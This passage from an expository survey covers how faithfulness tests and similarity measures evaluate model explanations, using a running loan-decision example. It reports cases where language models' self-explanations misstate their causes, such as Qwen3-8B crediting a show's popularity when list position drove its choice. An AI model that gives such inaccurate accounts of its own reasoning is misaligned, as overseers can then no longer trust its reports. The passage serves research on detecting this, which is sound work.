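An insertion test can reveal causes that an explanation leaves out. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a simple version in which the evaluator adds a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the added word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Suppose a language model made the lender's decisions from written applications. An evaluator could change "two debts" to "two recent debts" in an approved application and, if the model then refused it, check whether the new explanation mentions "recent".

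An explanation can pass this test by quoting the whole application, including the new word, without giving the word any importance. It can also fail unfairly by paraphrasing the word, for instance as "debts taken on last month". If the answer doesn't change, the test gives no result. Mayne and colleagues add that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes whole concepts instead of single words. It measures how strongly each concept affects the answer and compares this with the effect implied by the model's explanations. An explanation scores lower if it leaves out an important concept or cites a negligible one.

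In a reconstruction test, the evaluator builds a new input from the reasons stated in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. For the income explanation, this input is an application with income 2 and any values for debts and guarantor, which the loan model always refuses.

But the credit officer's note passes too. It mentions the applicant's income and two open debts, and the model refuses any application with those values. The test checks only whether the stated reasons are enough for the decision, so it doesn't detect that the debts were irrelevant or that the advice to pay them off was wrong. An explanation that repeats the entire application always passes, like the trivial rule. With language models, an explanation may also contain the answer, which the model may then copy from the rebuilt input. A failure can also be misleading, because a text built from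 a few reasons may look unlike the model's usual inputs.

Some tests change the explanation instead of the input. If a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the evaluator can cut the reasoning short, add a mistake or replace it with dots, and see whether the answer changes. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls the property behind these tests causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasoning. It distinguishes this from explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects how the model decides. An explanation can describe the model's reasons correctly and still fail all three tests if the model would reach the same answer without writing them down.

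### Do the tests recognise a faithful explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven of these measures by constructing pairs of explanations in which one should be faithful and the other not. They edited a model's stored facts to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version is edited to give Berlin as the capital of France, and the other to give London. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

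A measure's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation strictly higher, so random choice would score 0.5. The table gives the range over four tasks and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. It appears twice because it works for explanations written before or after the answer. The paraphrasing test rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same.

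| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Adding mistakes to the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 |

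No measure was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements, but the difference was statistically significant in only five.

The scores near zero mostly reflect how the formula treats ties. Word insertion gives a yes-or-no result, and neither explanation in a pair is likely to mention a random word added to the question. Both then get the same result, which counts as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava found the same effect when they made other measures yes-or-no. On one task, the score for the measure that cuts the reasoning short fell from 0.75 to 0.03.

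The low simulatability score is also weak evidence about the test proposed by Chen and colleagues, because the observer in this experiment had to predict the model's answer to the original question, and both explanations support that answer. The observer would need a changed question, such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?", to tell the Berlin version from the London version.

The extreme scores for CC-SHAP come from a task on analogies. The labels for that task are doubtful because the altered model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other one in fewer than half of the pairs. But the tests with graded scores also performed poorly on tasks where the alterations worked better. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) report in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about the same explanations.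 A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Experiments on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues avoid scoring the text of explanations altogether. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts from things that language models do unprompted and finds out by experiment what changes them. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
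2. **Screen.** A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a fixed yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the system discards investigations with low ratings.

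In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. The agent tried several edits:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
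| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the program | 93% |

The agent concluded that names which suggest the ends of a range mislead Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues don't use this explanation as a reference, convincing as it is, because they expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. Instead, they turn individual edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out edits in between. The claim about renaming to a and b is true because the change was 83 points, while a claim that the rest of the program matters would be false because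 the change was about 6.

The labels therefore come from measured outcomes, and they stay valid even if the agent has misunderstood the behaviour. A language model still judges whether each answer shows the behaviour, but it is asked the same question before and after the edit. The wide gap between the thresholds also makes labels less likely to be wrong by chance. With 30 answers per prompt, the standard error of a change is at most about 13 points, so a measured change of 50 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claims labelled false are slightly less certain, since an edit with a real effect of 30 points would still show 15 or less roughly one time in ten. Karvonen and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the edits and keeping only those that give the same result.

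They first used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders break them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true, either with one of the tools or without any. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

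The three tools did not improve Opus's score for Gemma, which was 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. They also didn't help with another target model or with GPT-5.5 as the observer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder (0.654, down from 0.793). The tool outputs often described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

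Some outputs misled the observers. In one conversation, Gemma filled in "xqc" when the user hadn't specified a streaming channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder instead described famous streamers, and the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The observers could only read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment, so the study doesn't cover tools that work by intervention.

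Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including ones based on a different source of conversations, and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score. They also got better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training data did not target hints. This is wider generalisation than Hase and Potts found, but the task is also easier to learn because the model only has to judge a suggested cause, rather than come up with one.

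Training models to write full explanations made the larger model better at recognising when a hint had influenced it (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but not the smaller one. On the new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Before training, the models' explanations did not help observers, which seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues' findings. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks do. Mayne and colleagues used short records with a handful of named features, so a model only has to name the right ones. CHIVE selects behaviour because it is unexpected, and the cause of that behaviour can be any detail of a long conversation. Self-explanations may therefore be least informative about unexpected behaviour, which most needs explaining.

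### Does better prediction show that the cause is right?

An explanation can improve predictions without describing what drives the model. Suppose an evaluator tests the credit officer's note on three changed applications, all without a guarantor: income 3 with debts 1, income 4 with no debts, and income 1 with debts 3. An observer who believes that debts determine the decision will correctly predict approval, approval and refusal. The note gets a perfect score because debts are lower whenever income is higher in these applications.

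The usual reply is that a wrong cause should fail once the evaluator chooses better edits. Here, one such edit is enough: if the applicant pays off both debts and keeps the same income, the note predicts approval, but the model refuses. CHIVE contains a similar case from a model that reasons before it answers. When asked to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. The show's popularity had not changed, so its position must have affected the choice.

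What the reply shows depends on the edits, and neither changing one feature at a time nor changing several together is enough on its own. Karvonen and colleagues discard edits that change several things at once, because such edits can't show which change was responsible. But no single change gets the loan applicant approved, so an evaluator who changed one feature at a time would conclude that no feature matters. Mayne and colleagues allow up to two changes, so their test also covers features that work in combination, but the two causes may then be harder to tell apart. An evaluator can address both problems by first finding a combination that changes the decision and then undoing each change separately.

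Mayne and colleagues accept that better prediction alone doesn't prove that an explanation gives the true criteria. As a control, they replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation helps equally, the replacement should make no difference. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations.

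Most of the benefit therefore requires no access to the model being explained. The borrowed explanations may still be right, since models that give the same answer may rely on the same features. Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such an advantage by training one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The second did just as well. The experiments differ too much for one to refute the other, but together they suggest that any self-knowledge contributes little to these scores.

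Even perfect edits test only claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. No edit could show whether the lender's program compares the applicant's income with 3 or looks up the decision in a stored table. Karvonen and colleagues limit the word "explanation" to claims about inputs and outputs.

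## Which similarity measures suit rules, counterfactuals and text?

Most of the tests so far compare an explanation with the model's behaviour. A similarity measure compares two explanations with each other, and evaluators need one in four situations:

- They have a reference explanation and want to score a new explanation against it.
- They want to test stability, so they explain two nearly identical inputs.
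- They want to test repeatability, so they explain the same input several times.
- They want to know how far different explanation methods agree about the same decision.

Only the first of these needs a reference, but the other three don't show whether an explanation is correct. A method that explained every refusal with "the model refuses everyone" would be perfectly stable and repeatable, even if the model accepted some people.

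A stability test needs a control run with no added noise, because a method with poor repeatability, which returns different rules for the same input, can look unstable. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) tested Anchors by adding random noise to each input 50 times, too little to change the prediction, and counting the different rules returned. On the COMPAS reoffending data, Anchors returned 10 different rules on average, compared with 1.5 for the paper's own method. But Anchors also returned about 7 different rules with no noise, so much of its apparent sensitivity to the input came from randomness in the method itself.

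Counting different rules is also a crude measure, because a rule with a slightly moved threshold counts as a completely new explanation. Better measures depend on the form of the explanation.

### Rules: wording and meaning

Jaccard similarity is the usual measure of overlap between two sets. It divides the number of elements they share by the number of elements in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

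The result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For rules, the elements can be the features or conditions in each rule, which are part of its wording, or the inputs it covers, which represent its meaning. The next table compares some rules for refusal in the loan model, with all 32 inputs equally likely.

| Pair of rules | Features | Conditions | Covered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Income at most 2" and "debts at least 2, no guarantor" | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
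| "Income at most 2" and "income at least 2" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Debts at least 2" and "debts at least 2, no guarantor" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Income at most 2" and "income below 3" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rules in the top row are both correct, but they share no feature and only 4 of the 20 inputs that they cover between them. "Income at least 2" and "debts at least 2" are both false, yet each shares more inputs with a correct rule than the two correct rules share with each other. The bottom row shows the weakness of comparing conditions. "At most 2" and "below 3" are written differently but mean the same, because incomes in the loan model are whole numbers.

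Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, argues for comparing meaning. Turney had worked with factory engineers who lost confidence in decision trees because each batch of data produced a very different tree, even when the trees predicted well. The proposed measure, which Turney takes from Schaffer (1992), is called agreement:

agree(f₁, f₂) = P(f₁(a) = f₂(a))

Here f₁ and f₂ are two complete rule sets (or any other models) and a is a randomly drawn input. Fidelity is the agreement between two models when one of them is the model being explained. The loan model's two complete rule sets have an agreement of 1, even though they share no rules.

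Turney objects that measures of wording tend to be ad hoc, can't compare a decision tree with a neural network because each representation needs its own measure, and count logically equivalent rules as different. Agreement avoids all three problems and is easy to estimate. With n random inputs, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 0.5/√n, so with 10,000 inputs it is at most half a percentage point, however many inputs are possible.

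The result depends on which inputs the evaluator draws. Turney prefers to make every combination of features equally likely, because two descriptions can match in ordinary experience and differ only in unusual cases. Turney's example is a philosopher who defined a person as a "featherless biped" until a pupil brought in a plucked chicken. In the loan example, if only 5% of applicants have a guarantor, the overlap between the false debts rule and the correct rule about debts and guarantor rises from 0.50 to 0.95. An evaluator who used only past applications would hardly notice the difference. However, making all combinations equally likely includes inputs that could never occur, which is also a problem for exact checks of rules.

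Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, take the opposite view, that wording is more relevant for explanations. They extract a rule set from each of ten random samples of the training data and list the features each rule set uses. They then average the Jaccard similarity over all 45 pairs of lists. This procedure ignores thresholds and directions, so it would treat "income at most 2" and "income at least 2" as identical.

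Wording matters to people who read the rules. An applicant who hears "your income is too low" one day and "you have two debts and no guarantor" the next will reasonably ask which it is, although both are correct. Turney's engineers also reacted to trees that looked different. But an auditor needs a measure of meaning to find out whether the rules now describe different behaviour, and it takes little extra work to report similarity in both wording and meaning.

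The similarity score also depends on how strict the measure is. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) describes a model that produces rules along with its predictions. When the model was trained on Yelp reviews with five random seeds, its explanations shared 90% of their conditions on average, but only 71% of explanations were identical. Some of this variation may come from the retrained model rather than its explanations. *CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) avoids this problem by keeping the model fixed. It also uses a stricter test, calling a method stable only if every run returns the same rule set.

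### Rankings of features

Some explanations rank features by importance, and a difference at the top of a ranking usually matters more than one at the bottom. Rank-biased overlap takes this into account. Hemker and colleagues use it to compare the features that matter most in a rule set with those that SHAP and LIME rank highest for the neural network. For two rankings S and T, the formula is:

RBO(S, T) = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d, summed over depths d = 1, 2, 3, ...

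A_d is the share of the first d features that both rankings have in common. The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

Rank-biased overlap scores are hard to interpret without the value of p. Suppose we compare the ranking income, debts, guarantor with one that swaps the last two features and another that swaps the first two. With scores rescaled so that identical rankings get 1, the results are 0.86 and 0.43 when p = 0.5, and 0.83 and 0.63 when p = 0.9. The second score rises by almost half although the rankings haven't changed. Rank-biased overlap also doesn't compare thresholds, and it doesn't suit a single short rule, whose conditions have no order of importance.

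### Counterfactuals

Rankings don't suit counterfactuals either. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, point out that a counterfactual lists changes without ranking them, and that some methods produce six changes where others produce two. The simplest alternative is the Jaccard similarity of the changed features. The debt option changes income and debts, and the guarantor option changes income and guarantor, so they share one of three features and score 1/3.

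Jaccard similarity doesn't show whether one counterfactual is just a shorter version of the other. Brughmans and colleagues therefore prefer a one-way measure, which they call feature disagreement:

disagreement(A, B) = |A \ B| / |A|

Two counterfactual methods, A and B, can be compared by the share of the features changed by A that B leaves unchanged. Brughmans and colleagues calculated this share for ten methods on 40 datasets. On random forests, WIT has nearly the same Jaccard similarity with NICE(prox) (0.51) as with GeCo (0.49). But NICE(prox) mostly changes a subset of the features that WIT changes: WIT leaves only 3% of NICE(prox)'s changed features unchanged, while NICE(prox) leaves 49% of WIT's unchanged. For WIT and GeCo, the shares in the two directions are similar, at 40% and 36%.

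The same study reports a "scaled L0 distance" between methods. Its printed formula counts the features that two counterfactuals share, but the published values are 0 when a method is compared with itself. The values must therefore measure differences, so a reader who relied on the formula would interpret them backwards.

Feature overlap also ignores the direction of a change. "Pay off one debt" and "take on another debt" change the same feature and get a Jaccard similarity of 1. An evaluator can fix this by counting a feature as shared only if both counterfactuals move it in the same direction. The two debt suggestions then score 0, and the debt and guarantor options keep their 1/3 because both raise income. Categorical features have no direction, so they should count as shared only if both counterfactuals change them to the same value.

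The evaluator can account for the size of the changes by measuring the distance between the two changed inputs. The Gower distance between the debt option (income 3, debts 1, no guarantor) and the guarantor option (income 3, debts 2, guarantor) is (0 + 1/3 + 1)/3 = 0.44. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that implementations usually fall back on general measures such as Gower's or Euclidean distance. The choice of units and weights matters as much here as it does for the distance from the original input.

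This distance is always small when both counterfactuals are close to the original input, even if they share no changes. It can't exceed the sum of their distances from that input, which is 0.22 + 0.44 = 0.67 for the two loan options. Dividing the distance by that maximum gives 0.67, on a scale where 0 means identical counterfactuals and 1 means no shared change. Without this step, methods that make small changes will appear to agree with each other more than methods that make large ones.

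### Images, time series, graphs and sets

For images, a pixel-by-pixel distance can be large when one picture is shifted slightly, even though people would see no difference. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. Another approach compares the activations that two images produce in a trained neural network. It is less sensitive to small shifts but depends on what that network has learned. To compare where two counterfactuals changed the image, the evaluator can mark the changed pixels in each and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two regions, though this ignores what the pixels changed into.

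Shifts in time cause the same problem for time series. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 have an L1 distance of 2, but dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress either series to align them, gives a distance of 0. That is sensible for heartbeats recorded with slightly different starting times, but misleading for a fraud model that treats a payment at 3 a.m. differently from one at noon, because warping removes the difference the model uses.

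For graphs, edit distance is the smallest number of additions, deletions and relabellings of nodes and edges that turns one graph into the other. Computing it is NP-hard in general. Two counterfactuals for the same graph usually keep its node names, so the evaluator can compare the lists of edited edges instead. This can miss symmetries. For example, removing either hydrogen atom from a water molecule gives the same result, but the two edits share no edge.

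Comparing methods that return several counterfactuals also requires a way to match the sets. Suppose one method offers the loan applicant the debt option and the guarantor option. Another offers income 3 with no debts and income 4 with debts 1, both without a guarantor. Both of the second method's counterfactuals are at a Gower distance of 0.11 from the debt option, so their average distance to the nearest counterfactual in the first set is 0.11. In the opposite direction the average is 0.33, because the guarantor option is 0.56 from the nearest counterfactual in the second set.

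An average in only one direction can therefore hide a missing alternative. Matching each counterfactual with exactly one from the other set also gives 0.33 here, but it requires sets of equal size or a penalty for unmatched counterfactuals. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any counterfactual to its nearest neighbour in the other set. Here it is 0.56 because one suggestion has no close counterpart.

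### Why one "not" barely changes a text score

Most measures for text come from research on translation and summarisation. BLEU counts sequences of words that a new text shares with a reference:

BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the reference, and b lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE is usually the share of the reference's words or sequences that reappear in the new text. METEOR matches individual words and, if there are several references, keeps the best score. This is useful for explanations because a decision can have more than one correct explanation, but someone has to write a reference for each one.

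Suppose the reference is "A guarantor would not have helped". The statement "A guarantor would have helped" means the opposite but has an F1 score of 0.91, the harmonic mean of the share of its words found in the reference (5/5) and the share of the reference's words found in it (5/6). "Refusal was certain even with someone backing the loan" has the right meaning but an F1 score of 0. Both statements score 0 on BLEU because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. In a longer text, a missing "not" affects only a few sequences, so BLEU falls much less. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) finds that METEOR's weighting doesn't penalise a missing negation heavily either.

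Embedding measures are designed to recognise paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, and two embeddings are similar if the angle between them is small. BERTScore computes an embedding for each word in its context and looks for the most similar word in the other text. For a reference with m words, the recall part of the score is:

R = (1/m) Σ max cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

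where rᵢ is a word in the reference and the maximum is over all words cⱼ in the new text. In the guarantor example, every word of the reference except "not" has an exact counterpart, so the score stays high.

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a test by Leung and colleagues in which BERTScore and Sentence-BERT, another embedding measure, rated sentences as highly similar to their negations. The test had only 20 pairs, but larger collections of altered sentences showed the same insensitivity to negation. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" differ by only a prefix.

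One reason may be how researchers define similarity. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), common definitions depend mainly on topic and reserve a score of 0 for texts about different topics. This is a particular weakness for explanations, because every explanation of the loan refusal is about income, debts and guarantors.

Entailment models address negation directly, because they classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A good one would classify the two guarantor sentences as contradictory. Running it in both directions also shows whether one explanation says more than the other. The long explanation of the refusal (that the income is too low, and that neither fewer debts nor a guarantor would have helped) implies "the income is too low" but is not implied by it. However, "the income is too low" and "there are two debts and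 no guarantor" neither imply nor contradict each other, so the model can only show that they differ. The model will also misclassify some pairs.

### Do text scores match human ratings?

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) was an early test of these scores on explanations. Eighty-five people explained three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how events such as a burglary and an alarm influence each other. Cleaning the data left 250 explanations, and another group rated a selection of them for informativeness and clarity. BERTScore and BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of text, correlated better with the ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did.

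The ratings were not very consistent. Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations on which raters were almost evenly split between good and bad. Even then, agreement was only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. No automatic score can closely match every rater when the raters differ this much. Removing the disputed explanations also made the task easier than it would be in practice.

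Two other studies suggest that the advantage of embeddings is modest. *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations for questions about images. BERTScore and METEOR did best, but the highest correlation was only 0.293. On one dataset, where the explanations were more speculative and could vary more, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. *BEAMetrics* (2021), which covers several text-generation tasks, found that the better measures correlated almost equally with human judgements of correctness. The average correlations were 0.120 for BLEU, 0.142 for ROUGE and METEOR, and 0.143 for BLEURT.

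Researchers still report these scores. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) describes BLEU as a standard score for systems that explain entailment decisions, although it captures quality only loosely. To estimate how plausible users would find generated explanations, Sun compares them with human ones using BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU. The highest SacreBLEU for one group of models on a common-sense dataset was 10.6 out of 100. Even the highest-scoring explanations therefore used different words from the human ones, but the score doesn't show whether they were wrong.

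### Language models as judges

A language model can follow instructions that a fixed formula can't, such as "ignore differences in wording, but check whether both explanations name the same cause". The Czech and Slovak study uses a language model as a judge to score similarity, partly to deal with negation. But most evidence about such judges comes from tasks where they rate one text at a time.

How well judges match people depends on the criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges could substitute well for people on questions about causes and suggested fixes, but agreement was lower on brevity. The people never agreed unanimously about brevity, so there was no clear human standard to match.

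Judges can also disagree with each other. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three models to rate self-explanations. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings for trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.86, but Gemma3-27B's had almost no correlation with either (0.01 and −0.09). All three agreed much more about coherence. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with those in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, with a p-value of 0.10, which implies only about a dozen data points, too few to detect a moderate correlation.

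*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked judges whether passages selected from human rights cases were sufficient to explain a predicted outcome. When shown examples of a legal expert's reasoning, most judges reached only fair agreement with that expert. This estimate of agreement was unreliable because it came from only 30 documents, and the judges often disagreed about the same document.

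Reports of high agreement also depend on which people the judge has to match. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two groups evidently valued different things. The same could happen with explanations if developers and loan applicants rated them.

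Combining several people's ratings into one label can also make a judge seem better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three studies of judges in software engineering. It compared each judge with a person whose ratings were left out of the combined label, so that both faced the same task. The best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed to do especially well on code summaries that divided the raters, but people compared in the same way showed the same advantage, which came from how the researchers had selected and combined the ratings.

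### Averages, worst cases and chance

Researchers usually average similarity over many comparisons. Suppose a method explains the loan applicant's refusal ten times, giving the income rule nine times and the false debts rule once. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 36 match and 9 share no feature, so the average Jaccard similarity is 0.8 and the lowest is 0. If the method gave each rule five times, the average would fall to 0.44, but the lowest would still be 0. A rare failure is therefore easy to miss in the average, and the minimum doesn't show how rare the failure is. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it is comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

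Averaging over applicants loses further information. An average of 0.8 could mean that every applicant gets slightly different explanations each time, or that one applicant in five gets completely different ones. Reporting the share of applicants who score below a fixed threshold would distinguish these cases.

A worst-case rule can also combine judges' ratings. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) evaluates explanations of the internal workings of neural networks and keeps the lower of two judges' scores. An incorrect explanation then gets a high score only if both judges rate it highly, but some good explanations also lose their high scores. If each judge independently recognised 90% of the good explanations, only 81% would get a high score from both. Judges also rated the soundness of plans to validate an explanation, but their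 chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.48, so the paper recommends against using those ratings as a main result.

That correction is necessary because raters can agree by luck. If two people each approve 90% of explanations at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses to evaluate judges, removes this effect:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two careless raters get a kappa of 0. In *Judge's Verdict*, people had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, and a judge counts as human-like if its average is within one standard deviation of that figure. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes a score that places a judge between random ratings and a human baseline.

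The same correction changes the result for the two loan counterfactuals. Each changes two of the three features, and any two such pairs share at least one feature. If both methods chose their two features at random, the average Jaccard similarity would be 5/9, or 0.56. The observed 1/3 is therefore below chance, and the formula for kappa gives (1/3 − 5/9)/(1 − 5/9) = −0.5.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, build a chance baseline into their measure of repeatability. It was meant for the most important features in repeated attributions, but it works for any sets of features:

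φ = 1 − [(1/d) Σ sᵢ²] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

d is the number of features, k̄ is the average number selected per run, and sᵢ² is the sample variance of a variable that is 1 when a run selects feature i and 0 when it doesn't. The numerator measures how much the selection varies between runs, and the denominator is the variation expected from random selection. The score can be negative when there are few runs, although Velmurugan and colleagues describe it as lying between 0 and 1. For the two loan counterfactuals, it is also −0.5.

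Without such a baseline, long explanations appear to agree more than short ones. Brughmans and colleagues found that methods of every kind had fewer unmatched changes when compared with methods that aim for realistic counterfactuals. The methods that aim for realism change more features, so they are more likely to include the ones another method changes.

The expected overlap depends on which inputs the evaluator draws random sets from. "Income at most 2" covers 16 of the 32 loan inputs, and "debts at least 2, no guarantor" covers 8. If the sets are drawn from all 32 inputs with equal probability, rules about different features always overlap as much as expected by chance, here 1/2 × 1/4 × 32 = 4 inputs. But both rules are correct, so they can cover only the 20 refused inputs. Random sets of 16 and 8 from those 20 would share 6.4 inputs on average, so the observed 4 is lower than expected.

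### Choosing a measure

| Form | Measure | Use | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Jaccard similarity of features or conditions | Whether readers see a similar rule | Equivalent rules in different words; thresholds, if only features count |
| Rules | Jaccard similarity of covered inputs | Whether two rules apply to the same cases | Wording; results depend on how common each input is |
| Rule sets | Agreement | Whether two sets make the same decisions | Wording; rare inputs, if the evaluator draws only from records |
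| Ranked features | Rank-biased overlap | Whether the most important features match | Thresholds and directions; results depend on p |
| Counterfactuals | Jaccard similarity of changed features | Whether the same features change | Direction and size of changes |
| Counterfactuals | One-way feature disagreement | Whether one changes a subset of the other's features | Direction and size of changes |
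| Counterfactuals | Distance between changed inputs | How different the resulting inputs are | The user's effort; looks small if both are near the original |
| Sets of counterfactuals | Nearest-neighbour or one-to-one matching | Whether each suggestion has a counterpart | A missing alternative, if the evaluator averages in one direction |
| Images | SSIM or distance between activations | Whether two images look alike | Small details that affect the model |
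| Time series | Dynamic time warping | Whether two series have the same shape | Timing |
| Graphs | Edit distance or overlap of edited edges | How many edits separate two graphs | Importance of each edit; symmetries, if only edge names count |
| Text | BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | Whether the wording is nearly the same | Negation and paraphrase |
| Text | BERTScore and other embedding measures | Whether texts have similar content in different words | Negation; differences within one topic |
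| Text | Entailment in both directions | Contradictions, and whether one text says more | Correct explanations that name different causes |
| Text | Language model as judge | Comparison on criteria stated in words | Results vary with the judge and the people it has to match |

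## How can explanations of different forms be compared?

No similarity measure applies directly to explanations of different forms, such as a rule and a sentence. An evaluator has to translate at least one of them first, and the score then depends on the translation.

Suppose the lender tells the refused loan applicant (income 2, debts 2, no guarantor), "You were refused because your income is too low." One reader takes this to mean the rule "if income is at most 2, refuse", which is correct. Another takes it to mean that a higher income alone would have changed the decision, which is false because the model also refuses applicants with income 3 or 4, two debts and no guarantor. The sentence is either equivalent to the income rule or an invalid counterfactual, depending on the reader, so no single similarity score can be right for both.

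Both readings are reasonable, since the word "because" doesn't show which of them the lender means.

Evaluators can compare explanations of different forms by reducing them to something they share. The usual choices are the features an explanation names, the inputs it makes a claim about, and the predictions it lets someone make, though each choice loses some information.

### Features

One way to compare explanations of any form is to keep only the names of the features each one mentions and compute the Jaccard similarity between the two sets. The income rule and the debt option (income 3, debts 1) mention two features between them and share one, so they score 0.5.

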